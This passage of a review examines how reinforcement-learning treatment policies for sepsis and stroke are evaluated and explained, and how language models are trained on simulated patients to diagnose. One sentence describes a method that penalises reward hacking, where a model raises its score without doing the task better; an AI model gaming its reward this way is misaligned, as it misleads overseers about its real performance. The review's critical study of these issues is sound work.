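Other analyses in the study gave similar results. When the outcome was disability at one year, the gain fell from +0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 after the adjustment. The study also used a method from outside reinforcement learning, which fits a separate outcome model for each treatment and compares their predictions. The apparent effect under this method fell by 75%, and by 90% among patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. None of the treatments compared was associated with significantly fewer repeat strokes.

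When Rhee adjusted only the disability score and left the deterioration penalty alone, the gain fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065, so the policy looked worse than the doctors. Adjusting the penalty as well raised the gain to +0.0025, though this rebound could be chance (p = 0.279). Rhee reports that the first adjustment explains 218.6% of the total change, a share above 100% because that adjustment lowered the gain below its final value.

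Subtracting predicted severity can also remove some of the real benefit. Rhee estimates this loss at up to 27%. Correcting for a loss that large would raise the adjusted gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045, which is still under 3% of a point on the mRS.

The study was a poor test of what reinforcement learning can do. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the patient features stayed the same, and the one new clinical measurement was missing for about 80% of patients, so the data contained hardly any sequence to learn from. Care at these hospitals was also already close to the guidelines, with more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder that causes clots, receiving an anticoagulant. The result is weak evidence about hospitals where treatment varies more or about decisions such as when to give clot-dissolving drugs.

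### Direct Q-values and the six checks

Rhee also compared two ways of estimating the same gain. One takes the policy's predicted value directly from the Q-values learned during training, and the other uses fitted Q-evaluation. Across about 450 training runs, the direct estimates were between 5 and 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. A gain of 0.003 could thus appear as anything from 0.015 to 0.39, and the upper figure would be worth more than two points on the mRS. Higher direct estimates are expected because Q-learning tends to overestimate values.

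Rhee suggests that published gains of 0.10 to 0.32 might shrink to between 0.001 and 0.003. Rhee calls this speculative, but the case for it is even weaker than that, for two reasons. The calculation uses only the most extreme ratio. Rhee also reports that the three clinical papers under review, including the AI Clinician paper, relied on importance sampling or matched patients, so the overestimate in direct Q-values does not apply to their main results.

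Rhee drew on this experience to write six checks for anyone who reports that a policy beats doctors. Rhee's review did not include OVISS, but the checks are easy to apply to it.

| Check | Rhee's stroke data | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and distrust direct Q-values at least twice as high | Direct values 5 to 131 times as high | Article reports weighted importance sampling instead |
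| 2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample is at least 10% of the data | 0.21% | No figure in the article |
| 3. Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding | 18.37 | 1.46 |
| 4. Remove predicted prognosis from the reward | Gain fell to +0.0025 | Not in the article |
| 5. Confirm the result with other causal methods | Gain mostly disappeared | Weighted regression, odds ratio 0.81 |
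| 6. Check whether subgroup results are stable | Stable by severity, unstable by hospital | No significant differences by age, sex or race |

The fourth check is the most original and the easiest to add, since it needs only data that a developer already has. The third is the weakest as Rhee applied it. Rhee's E-value of 18.37 is not comparable with the 1.46 in OVISS, because Rhee converted the gain into a risk ratio by dividing it by its standard error. With that method, a larger study would give a higher, more reassuring E-value for the same tiny effect. The usual conversion divides by the spread between patients. If mRS scores typically vary by about two points, that conversion would give an E-value near 1.2, and the gain would have failed the check.

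Passing the first check also doesn't guarantee that a policy works. Frost and colleagues found that fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns up to three times too high on glucose data binned into fixed intervals. All six checks use the same records, so they can all miss a factor that nobody recorded.

Rhee is the study's only author and works at the AI research centre of JLK, a company in Seoul. A commercial affiliation is less of a worry for a null result than for a claim of benefit, but the checklist has no independent support yet. Rhee acknowledges that it came from one Korean registry and that its thresholds, such as the 10% in the second check, still need testing on other data.

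### What new records can and cannot test

Testing a policy on records from another hospital can reveal whether it depends on local habits or on the way one database codes its variables. It can also show how often the policy's advice would differ from local practice, and whether enough patients have received the recommended treatment to draw conclusions about it. If the policy's advantage disappears at the second hospital, it is not ready for use there, and probably not anywhere else.

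Success is harder to interpret, because similar results across hospitals may reflect shared biases as well as shared biology. If attentive teams everywhere start vasopressin early and also give antibiotics early, the odds ratio will be about 0.81 everywhere, even if the timing of vasopressin has no effect. Adding a hundred more hospitals would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias. Differences between hospitals can mislead too. At first, the stroke policy seemed to offer the largest gains at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it most (correlation −0.495 across 20 hospitals). The correlation shrank to −0.026 after Rhee removed predicted severity from the reward, so the first figure was an artefact and would have misled a developer choosing where to install the policy.

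Records also cannot show what doctors will do with the advice, or how patients fare in states that are rare under current practice. If 87% of patients in septic shock received vasopressin, many would be patients who now get norepinephrine alone, and the records contain few similar patients who were given vasopressin. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends treating most such outputs as hypotheses.

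According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings. If the model lowers mortality from 40% to 35%, a trial that randomises individual patients would need roughly 1,500 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true effect is closer to the risk ratio of 0.95 from earlier vasopressin trials, the trial would need more than 9,000 in each group.

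## Sepsis policies designed to be interpretable

With so little trial evidence, doctors may have to judge a policy's advice by the reasons behind it. Some developers explain a neural network after training it, while others build the policy from rules that a doctor can read. A doctor can rely on either kind of policy only if the explanation accurately reflects how the policy chooses treatments.

### Rankings of what mattered

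Feature-importance scores measure how strongly each input affects a model's output. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes two ways to calculate them for a treatment policy. Permutation shuffles only one measurement, such as lactate, among patients and records how much the recommended treatments change. Pruning cuts the measurement's connections into the neural network and checks how the policy's behaviour changes, for example whether the modelled chance of survival falls.

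Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, divide a single output among the inputs. Each input's share is the change in the output when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor when given neither blood pressure nor lactate, 0.10 µg/kg/min when given only a low pressure, 0.02 when given only a high lactate, and 0.20 when given both. Low pressure adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.18 if it comes second, so its share is 0.14. Lactate's share is 0.06, and the two shares add up to the full dose.

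These shares explain the dose but not the benefit the policy predicts for it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) therefore explains a policy's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately.

Tan and colleagues trained random forests to imitate their sepsis policy and then shuffled the forests' inputs to rank their importance, much as the AI Clinician's developers had done. Such a ranking can also be wrong about the policy, because it measures which inputs the forests use. For example, if a policy simply repeats the patient's last vasopressor dose, a forest without access to that dose has to predict it from other measurements, and low blood pressure is a good predictor. The ranking would put blood pressure first, which doctors would find sensible, even though the policy doesn't use blood pressure.

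### Attention maps and tests of faithfulness

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, offer another apparent explanation through their attention weights, which determine how much information each output takes from each earlier item in a sequence. A map of these weights may not show which measurements mattered, because an item with a high weight may have no effect on the output. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found that attention improved predictions from clinical notes but that treating the weights as explanations was unwarranted.

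Researchers can test a particular model by removing the inputs that an explanation highlights. In *CVTA* (2026), a model for irregular time series, setting the three lowest attention weights to zero had almost no effect on prediction error, which supports the view that those variables were unimportant, as their low weights implied.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of six explanation methods, using models that predicted death, length of stay or a diabetic emergency from MIMIC-IV records. If a method is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the prediction a lot, and removing the others should change it little. LIME did worse than a random ranking in three of nine combinations of model and task, while SHAP did better than random in all nine. On the models that had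 attention, the best method overall combined attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. The models only made predictions, so these results may not carry over to treatment policies.

### The medical decision transformer

Abdul Rahman, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, built a sepsis policy called MeDT that lets doctors set goals for a patient. Unlike Q-learning, a decision transformer does not look for the dose with the highest value. It learns to predict the dose that clinicians gave, using the patient's history and the eventual outcome:

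P(aₜ | s₁ … sₜ, r, k₁ … kₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Here s stands for the patient's states, a for the doses and r for the outcome. To get advice, a doctor sets r to survival, and the network predicts the dose associated with that outcome. MeDT adds the goals k, which are severity scores for the next four hours. Six of the scores cover organ systems, including the heart and circulation, the lungs and the kidneys, and a seventh covers everything else. A doctor worried about a patient's kidneys can request a better kidney score and see whether the dose changes.

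This makes the policy easier to question, but its answers must be interpreted carefully. In training, each goal was the score that the patient actually reached, so the policy responds to a goal by recommending the treatment given to patients who reached it, whether or not the treatment was the reason. Patients whose circulation is about to recover often need less vasopressor. Asking the policy for better circulation could therefore lower the dose for a patient who needs more.

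Abdul Rahman and colleagues used records of 19,633 patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual four-hour intervals and 25 actions. A second network simulated how test patients would respond over ten intervals. Their average severity on SAPS II, a scale from 0 to 163, ended at 40.31 with MeDT, 40.38 with a decision transformer without the goals, and 40.50 with plain imitation of clinicians. By this estimate, the goals barely improved the average. For the sickest patients, MeDT did slightly worse than the version without goals, at 40.35 against 40.06.

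The team used heat maps of relevance to make the policy interpretable. Because raw attention weights are a noisy guide, they used a gradient-based method closely related to the one that later did best in tests by Fan and colleagues. In the one patient they showed, the second and third intervals mattered most, and the liver goal mattered more than the others. They suggested that a doctor could distrust advice that relied on clinically irrelevant inputs, but they did not report testing whether removing the highlighted inputs changed the dose. Even a faithful heat map of this kind would show that an input such as lactate mattered, but not whether a higher lactate raised or lowered the dose.

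### An audit with altered lactate

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested whether recommended treatment rises with lactate. It should, because sepsis guidelines treat high lactate as a reason to intensify resuscitation. They took real patient records, replaced the lactate value in all six recent intervals with a fixed level, and left everything else unchanged. They repeated this for 15 levels. They call this method a counterfactual clinical audit and presented it at the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium in November 2026.

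In their decision transformer, treatment fell about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the extreme values. The rank correlation between lactate and treatment was −0.67. The abstract describes this as a fall in vasopressor dose, but treatment was measured as √(fluid² + vasopressor²), so less fluid could account for some or all of the fall.

Another test of vasopressor dosing lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while also raising heart rate and lactate. On MIMIC-III, the decision transformer's doses rose about equally fast in both cases. On MIMIC-IV, it gave less vasopressor when all three measures worsened than when only blood pressure fell, which is stronger evidence that it doses the drug dangerously.

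The audit tested MedDT, which Ren and Liao built from the general decision transformer of 2021, rather than the MeDT model from 2024. Unlike MeDT, MedDT has no organ goals, outputs continuous doses instead of 25 combinations, and uses six intervals of history instead of up to 20. The audit therefore does not show that MeDT has the same fault. Showing that would require an audit of MeDT itself. The 2024 study reported that MeDT's doses rose with severity, but it compared different patients. A policy that copied earlier doses would show the same pattern, because sicker patients have usually received more treatment already.

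### Imitating the end of treatment

Ren and Liao attribute the falling doses to "toxic mimicry". When a dying patient moves to comfort care, doctors may stop vasopressors even though lactate is very high. This change of purpose was not labeled in the training data, so a model that imitates doctors may learn to treat less when lactate is very high. Access to past doses could make this worse, because the model can continue a withdrawal that has already begun.

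The explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao did not test it directly. A direct test would use clinical notes to find the patients who moved to comfort care, remove them from the data, retrain the model and repeat the audit. One reason to doubt the explanation is that nearly all such patients die, so setting the desired outcome to survival should steer a decision transformer away from the treatment they received. Ren and Liao do not report which outcome they requested in the audit.

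Their alternative, HCT-RL, does not take past doses as input, uses conservative Q-learning, and gives less weight to common actions. The treatment it recommended rose steadily with lactate, by about 10%. Because the two models differ in several ways, the comparison cannot show that past doses caused the fault. Leaving out past doses is also risky, since it sharply increased recommended doses in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. The audit checks only whether treatment changes in the right direction, so it could pass a policy that overdoses every patient.

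Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard measure, gave the model that failed the audit a slightly higher score than the other model (65.3 against 63.4), so it missed the problem that the audit found. The lactate result comes from one training run per model, chosen from five because it had the lowest prediction error. Ren and Liao acknowledge that the audit treats measurements as independent. In a real patient, a different lactate would usually come with different blood pressure and different earlier treatment.

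### Limiting a policy to common treatments

A policy that doctors can read directly needs no separate explanation. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Matsson (2025) starts with a readable model of what clinicians already do. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives the details.

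The algorithm fits decision trees to clinicians' choices. Each tree asks a series of questions about the patient and ends in groups, called leaves, whose members had similar chances of getting each treatment. One tree covers the first treatment, another whether clinicians changed it later, and another what they changed it to. The new policy keeps only the k most common treatments for each patient and rescales their probabilities:

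π(a | s) = μ(a | s) / Z

Here μ is the clinicians' probability of choosing a treatment, and Z is the total probability of the k treatments the policy keeps. If clinicians gave treatment A to 50% of similar patients and B to 30%, a policy with k = 2 would choose A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%.

This limit also makes the policy easier to evaluate. The importance weight for a matching decision is π/μ = 1/Z, or 1.25 in the example. Over six decisions the weight reaches only 3.8, whereas weights for an unrestricted policy can reach the millions.

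A variant guided by outcomes picks whichever of the k treatments had the best average result in the leaf. The team tested both on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using data from the first 24 hours and a reward of ±100 for survival or death. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients each estimate is based on.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
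|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the three | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment has the highest estimated value, so the high scores are not trustworthy, including deep Q-learning's, which is about 15 points above that of the readable policies. The policy with three common treatments has the most credible estimate. Its advantage of 3.5 points corresponds to fewer than two extra survivors per 100 patients, and even that may reflect differences in how sick the patients were, as may VentPilot's apparent benefit.

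The trees were nearly as accurate as a recurrent neural network at predicting clinicians' choices for sepsis, with an AUC of 86.8% against 88.1%. The main drawback is that the policy can never recommend a rare treatment, even one that works better.

### Rules joined to a neural network

*Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, describes a system that combines written rules with a neural network. One rule recommends a medium vasopressor dose if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. The system scores how well a patient fits each condition on a scale from 0 to 1. A mean pressure of 55 mm Hg scores 0.88 for "low", and a lactate of 3.8 mmol/L scores 0.66 for "high". Multiplying the two scores together and then by the rule's weight of 0.8 gives about 0.46, the strength of the rule's support for that dose. Another component combines this support with the network's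 Q-values to choose the treatment.

A doctor can read the rules, but the Q-values may still outweigh them. Some rules come from clinical guidelines, while others summarise patterns in the choices of a previously trained Q-network. If that network had wrongly learned to withhold treatment from the sickest patients, a rule could repeat the mistake.

A language model then writes an explanation from the patient's data, the Q-values and the active rules. These inputs are relevant, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether the explanations identified what had determined the dose. Pei and colleagues warn that readers can mistake a fluent justification for evidence that a treatment works.

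Delphi, trained on 16,753 records from MIMIC-III and tested on 4,189, scored 1.47 in weighted importance sampling, compared with 0.94 for the AI Clinician. Without its rules it scored 0.91, so the rules appeared to improve performance. However, the score of 1.47 is suspicious. The other systems all scored below 1, which suggests a reward of +1 for survival, and a weighted average of such rewards cannot reach 1.47. Eight intensive-care doctors rated Delphi's advice above the treatment patients received, but their ratings cannot confirm a survival benefit.

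### A range of acceptable doses

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) describe a method that gives doctors a range of doses instead of a single dose. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and defined 200 patient states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They drew 100 random samples of patients with replacement and learned a separate set of Q-values from each. For each patient state, the method recommends the action with the highest value, rejects actions whose values are significantly lower, and accepts the rest. It marks actions that clinicians never took in that state as unobserved.

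That last label is especially useful because a Q-value alone does not show when the records contain no evidence for it. Allowing a range of actions also loses little value by the model's own estimates, since every accepted action has a value close to the best.

The method rejected 69.9% of clinicians' actual choices, with a stated confidence of 99%. This confidence is misleading because the statistical test compares two sets of 100 estimated values, which is enough to detect a small difference between heavily overlapping sets. The test can reject a dose even if that dose has a higher estimated value than the recommended one in about a third of random pairings. Running more samples would lead to more rejections, even with no additional patients.

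Resampling also cannot reveal confounding, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They found that policies favoured too little treatment when one state contained both mildly and severely ill patients. They reduced this bias by grouping patients by combinations of measurements strongly related to treatment and outcome. Even then, the estimated value of giving no vasopressors and minimal fluid was about as high as that of clinicians' care, which suggests that some bias remained.

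### Readable rules or tested performance

The main argument for readable rules is that doctors can recognise errors in them. Matsson and colleagues cite a deep policy from 2017 that recommended less vasopressor than clinicians gave to severely ill patients, with no visible reason. If a decision tree had learned from dying patients, it might contain the rule "if lactate is above 10 on day three, stop the vasopressor". An intensive-care doctor would immediately suspect that the rule came from patients receiving comfort care. Finding a similar pattern in a neural network took a purpose-built audit. Researchers also had to simulate patient courses to find the faults in the AI Clinician's table, because reading it was not enough.

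Those who would judge a policy by its tested performance can reply that doctors use many drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood, because trials have shown that they work. A clear rule can also fail, as the two-threshold rule for prostate cancer did when PSA readings contained errors. Liu and colleagues call a randomised trial the gold standard for a treatment guideline, and Ren and Liao say that a policy that passes their audit still needs prospective testing.

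Experts can recognise some bad rules by reading them, such as a rule that withholds treatment from patients in shock. They often can't judge a rule that chooses between two ordinary doses, because medical knowledge does not settle which is better. Researchers turned to patient records for those decisions. Reading a policy can therefore justify rejecting it, but is a poor way to prove that it works. A trial has limits too, since it measures an average effect and may include few patients from a rare group that the policy treats badly.

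### A clear rule from confounded records

Suppose a decision tree places 1,000 patients with low blood pressure and high lactate in one leaf. Clinicians gave half of them a moderate vasopressor dose and half a high dose. The clinicians could see which patients had mottled skin, a sign of worse illness, but the database did not record it.

| Patients | Moderate dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Without mottled skin | 80 of 400 died (20%) | 15 of 100 died (15%) |
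| With mottled skin | 60 of 100 died (60%) | 200 of 400 died (50%) |
| All patients in the leaf | 140 of 500 died (28%) | 215 of 500 died (43%) |

If mottling accounts for all the relevant difference in severity, the high dose is better for both groups. The tree has only the data in the bottom row, so a policy guided by outcomes adopts the rule "if blood pressure is low and lactate is high, give the moderate dose". A doctor can read that rule in seconds, and it describes exactly how the policy chose the dose.

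If the rule were followed, 400 of the 1,000 patients would die, compared with 355 under the clinicians' mixed practice and 325 if everyone received the high dose. Importance sampling on the same records would estimate only 280 deaths, because it would apply the death rate among patients who received the moderate dose to everyone. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors within a leaf can inflate estimates for their outcome-guided policy in this way.

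The readable tree gives doctors a chance to find the problem. They can look at the leaf and ask why their colleagues gave half of these apparently similar patients a higher dose. If someone mentions mottled skin, the hospital can start recording it, and the next tree can separate the two groups.

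## Language models trained to diagnose

A language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece, can ask about signs that a decision tree would miss because the database has no field for them, such as mottled skin. It can also order tests, make a diagnosis and give its reasons in ordinary sentences. Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to train language models to do all of this in simulated consultations. Doctors can read the model's questions and reasons, whereas a network that outputs only a dose provides neither. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the diagnosis, and the advice may depend on how the patient phrased a message.

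### Practice on simulated patients

In a simulated consultation, the state is the conversation so far, including any test results. The action is the model's next message, which may be a question, a test order or the final diagnosis. The model can try a question that no doctor asked and see the answer, which a sepsis policy learned from old records cannot do. This removes the problem of untried actions, but the quality of the simulated answers limits the quality of the training.

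Many of these systems learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model holds several consultations with the same simulated patient, and consultation i earns a total reward Rᵢ. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then adjusts the network to make messages more likely if they come from consultations with a positive Aᵢ and less likely otherwise. If four consultations receive rewards of 2.1, 1.5, 1.5 and −0.9, the mean is 1.05, the standard deviation is about 1.15, and the values of Aᵢ are 0.91, 0.39, 0.39 and −1.69. The procedure does not estimate Q-values, so a developer cannot look up how close the second-best diagnosis was to the best.

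*Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DoctorAgent-RL, an early system of this kind. Its developers first trained a model with seven billion parameters to imitate 1,000 medical dialogues. They then had it question a simulated patient, with a random limit on the length of each conversation. Because any conversation might be short, this encouraged the model to ask the most useful questions first.

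### DiagAgent

Hospital records contain results only for the tests that doctors ordered, so they lack the results a model needs when it orders a different test. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) supplies these results with a second language model, DiagGym, trained on records from MIMIC-IV. DiagGym receives the patient's background, the true diagnosis and the results so far, and generates a plausible result for the next test. Three physicians rated 100 of its simulated cases, and a majority judged 95% of them coherent, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model given the same task.

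The diagnosing model, DiagAgent, sees the patient's complaint and history but not the diagnosis. Its reward has three parts:

R = λ₁ r_diag + λ₂ r_exam + λ₃ r_turn

The first term rewards a correct diagnosis, the second relevant tests, and the third a short consultation. The λs set their relative weights.

The 14-billion-parameter version of DiagAgent correctly diagnosed 62.6% of 750 held-out MIMIC-IV cases, about 11 percentage points more than the best of 11 other language models. On 1,507 cases from other sources, such as published case reports and outpatient notes, its lead over Claude 4 Sonnet was 3.7 points (63.8% against 60.1%). The other models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't establish how DiagAgent compares with current models.

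Much of DiagAgent's lead may come from its longer consultations. It took 6.7 turns per case on average, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3, although the reward favoured short consultations. Qiu and colleagues did not report making the other models order as many tests, which would have shown whether DiagAgent chose better tests or just more of them. DiagAgent was also trained on DiagGym, which supplied the test results in the final comparison. Because DiagGym is given the diagnosis, its results may point to the disease more clearly than a real patient's would.

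In a separate test using real results, DiagAgent named the right disease 87.9% of the time when it was given everything the patient's doctors had found. Its accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when it had to choose what information to gather.

### Rewards for good questions

When a whole consultation gets a single score, GRPO gives a pointless question the same credit as the question that revealed the disease. Several teams have therefore added rewards for individual steps or for the evidence behind the answer.

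*MedAction* (2026) rewards a test only if the model's leading diagnosis does not then move further from the true one, with distance measured on a map of medical knowledge called PrimeKG. Under a simpler reward for ordering the same tests as the reference case, 15.2% of tests moved the diagnosis further from the true one, compared with 4.6% under the new reward. Some of that improvement could come from the model changing its diagnosis less often, since a diagnosis that never changes never moves away from the truth. The reward also gives no credit when a real but misleading result moves the diagnosis away from the truth, even if a good doctor would be right to change her mind for a while.

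*TrustMed-RL* (2026) gives only basic credit for a correct diagnosis if the case included an image and the model never obtained the specialist's report on it. This discourages lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards the model for ranking the true disease high in its list of possibilities and for proposing tests that fit the list. A larger language model rates the fit, and the method penalises reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without doing the task better.

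In realistic cases, nobody knows the ideal sequence of questions, so it is hard to tell which reward teaches the best questioning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses simple simulated cases for which the best strategy can be calculated exactly. These cases are less realistic, but they let researchers see how changing the reward affects what the model asks, when it stops asking and what it does next.

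### ResidencyRL

A stronger system came from Google in August 2026. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash, a capable general model, on about 57,000 invented cases. Each consultation could last up to 60 messages, and the model then submitted a diagnosis, an urgency rating, a management plan and clinical notes.

The simulated patients differ in personality and medical knowledge, and some withhold a decisive fact. One, a 33-year-old named Wendi, has swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if asked directly. The pill is lisinopril, which can cause this kind of swelling. In a published example, the model asked for the name, made the diagnosis and sent her to emergency care.

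The same example shows a flaw in the simulation. Wendi's profile lists a drink or two at weekends, but when the model asked about smoking, alcohol and drugs in one message, she answered "No, nothing else." Her answer fits the simulation's rules, because simulated patients are told to answer only the first of several questions and she has never smoked. A reader of the transcript would still conclude that she does not drink. Cancer specialists who reviewed other consultations also criticised the model for asking several questions at once.

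Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades each consultation. With every grade rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is:

R = 3 × [ 2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 (history + communication + notes + style) ] − penalties

A perfect diagnosis earns only 0.67 points and a perfect management plan 1 point. The penalty is 3 points for recommending something dangerous for the patient, which cancels everything a flawless consultation could earn, and 2 points for inventing clinical information. In cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, which Liévin and colleagues call adversarial, missing a warning sign also carries a 3-point penalty. The total penalty is capped at 3 points, so a second error after a 3-point one does not increase it.

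The table compares the model before and after this training. A diagnosis counts as good if the grader gave it at least 4 out of 5.

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis, ordinary cases | 86.4 | 88.4 |
| Good diagnosis, adversarial cases | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| Missed a critical question, adversarial cases | 65.5 | 43.5 |
| Missed a warning sign, adversarial cases | 45.5 | 31.5 |
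| Recommended a dangerous action, adversarial cases | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| Rated the urgency too low, adversarial cases | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Training clearly improved the questioning, but its effect on dangerous recommendations is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. The remaining failures also show why diagnostic accuracy is a poor measure of safety, since a model can correctly diagnose depression without asking about suicide. If 88% of the adversarial consultations ended in a good diagnosis and 43.5% missed a critical question, at least 31.5% did both.

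These scores come from the same kind of grader that supplied the reward, so they mainly show that the model learned what it was trained to do. Gemini models also wrote the cases and played the patients. If they share an error about a disease and the trained model makes the same mistake, the case and the patient's answers will be consistent with that mistake, and the grader will mark it correct.

Tests on separate benchmarks are better evidence. On 200 AgentClinic cases derived from MIMIC-IV, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 60.0%, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.079). On CRAFT-MD, the trained model diagnosed 84.5% of cases correctly from a complete written summary but only 62.8% when it had to question the patient. DiagAgent showed a similar gap.

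Physicians also compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced each one, and preferred the trained model in 87.6% of pairs. They rated it especially highly for gathering information. Because the comparison was between two versions of a language model, it does not show how either would compare with a doctor.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The largest recent result comparing AI with doctors is from Microsoft, which announced a study of its MAI-DxO system in *Science* in October 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). The system first appeared in a 2025 preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*.

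MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each started from a patient's initial complaint and chose which questions to ask and tests to order. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83.2% of the time and the physicians 36.1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The physicians could consult reference materials, and the tests they chose cost an estimated two to three times as much as the system's.

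MAI-DxO coordinates existing language models by giving them roles, rather than training a policy by reinforcement learning in consultations. One model questions the patient, another orders tests and a third challenges the others' conclusions, until the group agrees on a diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues note in their comparison of clinical systems that the instructions creating these roles leave the models' parameters unchanged. Any training the models had was done earlier by their own developers.

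Microsoft also tested models without the coordination. The table combines hard-case results from UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Model | Alone (%) | Coordinated by MAI-DxO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | nearly 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | almost 87 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | about 83 |

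GPT-5 with a short prompt already scored 43 points higher than the physicians. Coordination added only about four more points, but it cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 to about $5,400. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without coordination. The headline result therefore mostly shows how good general models have become at diagnosis. It does not show whether practice on simulated patients would improve them further.

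Coordination helped GPT-5.5 far more than GPT-5, even though GPT-5.5 is newer, possibly because GPT-5.5 stopped investigating too soon when it worked alone. If so, a longer prompt might have helped as much. Qiu and colleagues found that two other coordination systems barely improved DeepSeek-V3, and both ended their inquiries after fewer than 2.5 turns. Training can also add to the gains from coordination. Liévin and colleagues put Gemini 3.5 Flash into a framework that experts had tuned for it, and replacing the model with its ResidencyRL version still raised the overall clinical score from 3.93 to 4.43 out of 5.

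The comparison with physicians is less fair on the hard cases, because the study tested generalists working alone, while specialists or whole teams normally handle such patients. The journal had also published the cases, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The emergency cases are a fairer test, and the system still led on them by more than 33 points. But the physicians, like the system, worked from a simulation and could not see or examine a patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions.

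### The same facts in different words

Benchmark cases are usually well written, but real patients make spelling mistakes, exaggerate, apologise and leave things out. None of this should change the advice if the medical facts are the same. Liu studied a different problem with the health questionnaire, where the attacks altered the answers themselves.

Gourabathina and colleagues built a set of cases to test this in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025). They changed the patient's gender, the style of the language or the format of the case, and compared how the changes affected treatment choices by language models and clinicians. The comparison matters because clinicians are not perfectly consistent either.

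Some of these changes can alter medically relevant information. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that a new format can hide or play down a clinical detail. Changing a patient's gender can justifiably change the advice about abdominal pain, because only some patients could be pregnant. A fair test of gender bias therefore has to use conditions where sex makes no medical difference.

Confident phrasing can also affect a model. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) added outside opinions to medical exam questions. GPT-4o became less accurate when an opinion was stated as definite, and Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when a wrong opinion sounded authoritative. The study recommends hedged language in prompts to GPT-4o, which is sensible advice for doctors but does not protect worried patients. Newer models have replaced both, so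 the size of the effect has to be measured again. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines how patients frame their own questions, including leading questions like the one in its title.

Language models often give different answers to the same text, so a test of how wording affects them needs a baseline measured on unchanged text. In an invented example, researchers send a model the same 1,000 messages twice, and 40 answers differ, 20 changing from "see a doctor" to "stay at home" and 20 changing the other way. When they add spelling mistakes, 70 answers differ from the originals, 50 changing to "stay at home" and 20 to "see a doctor". The spelling mistakes therefore account for about 30 of the 70 changes, all from "see a doctor" to "stay at home".

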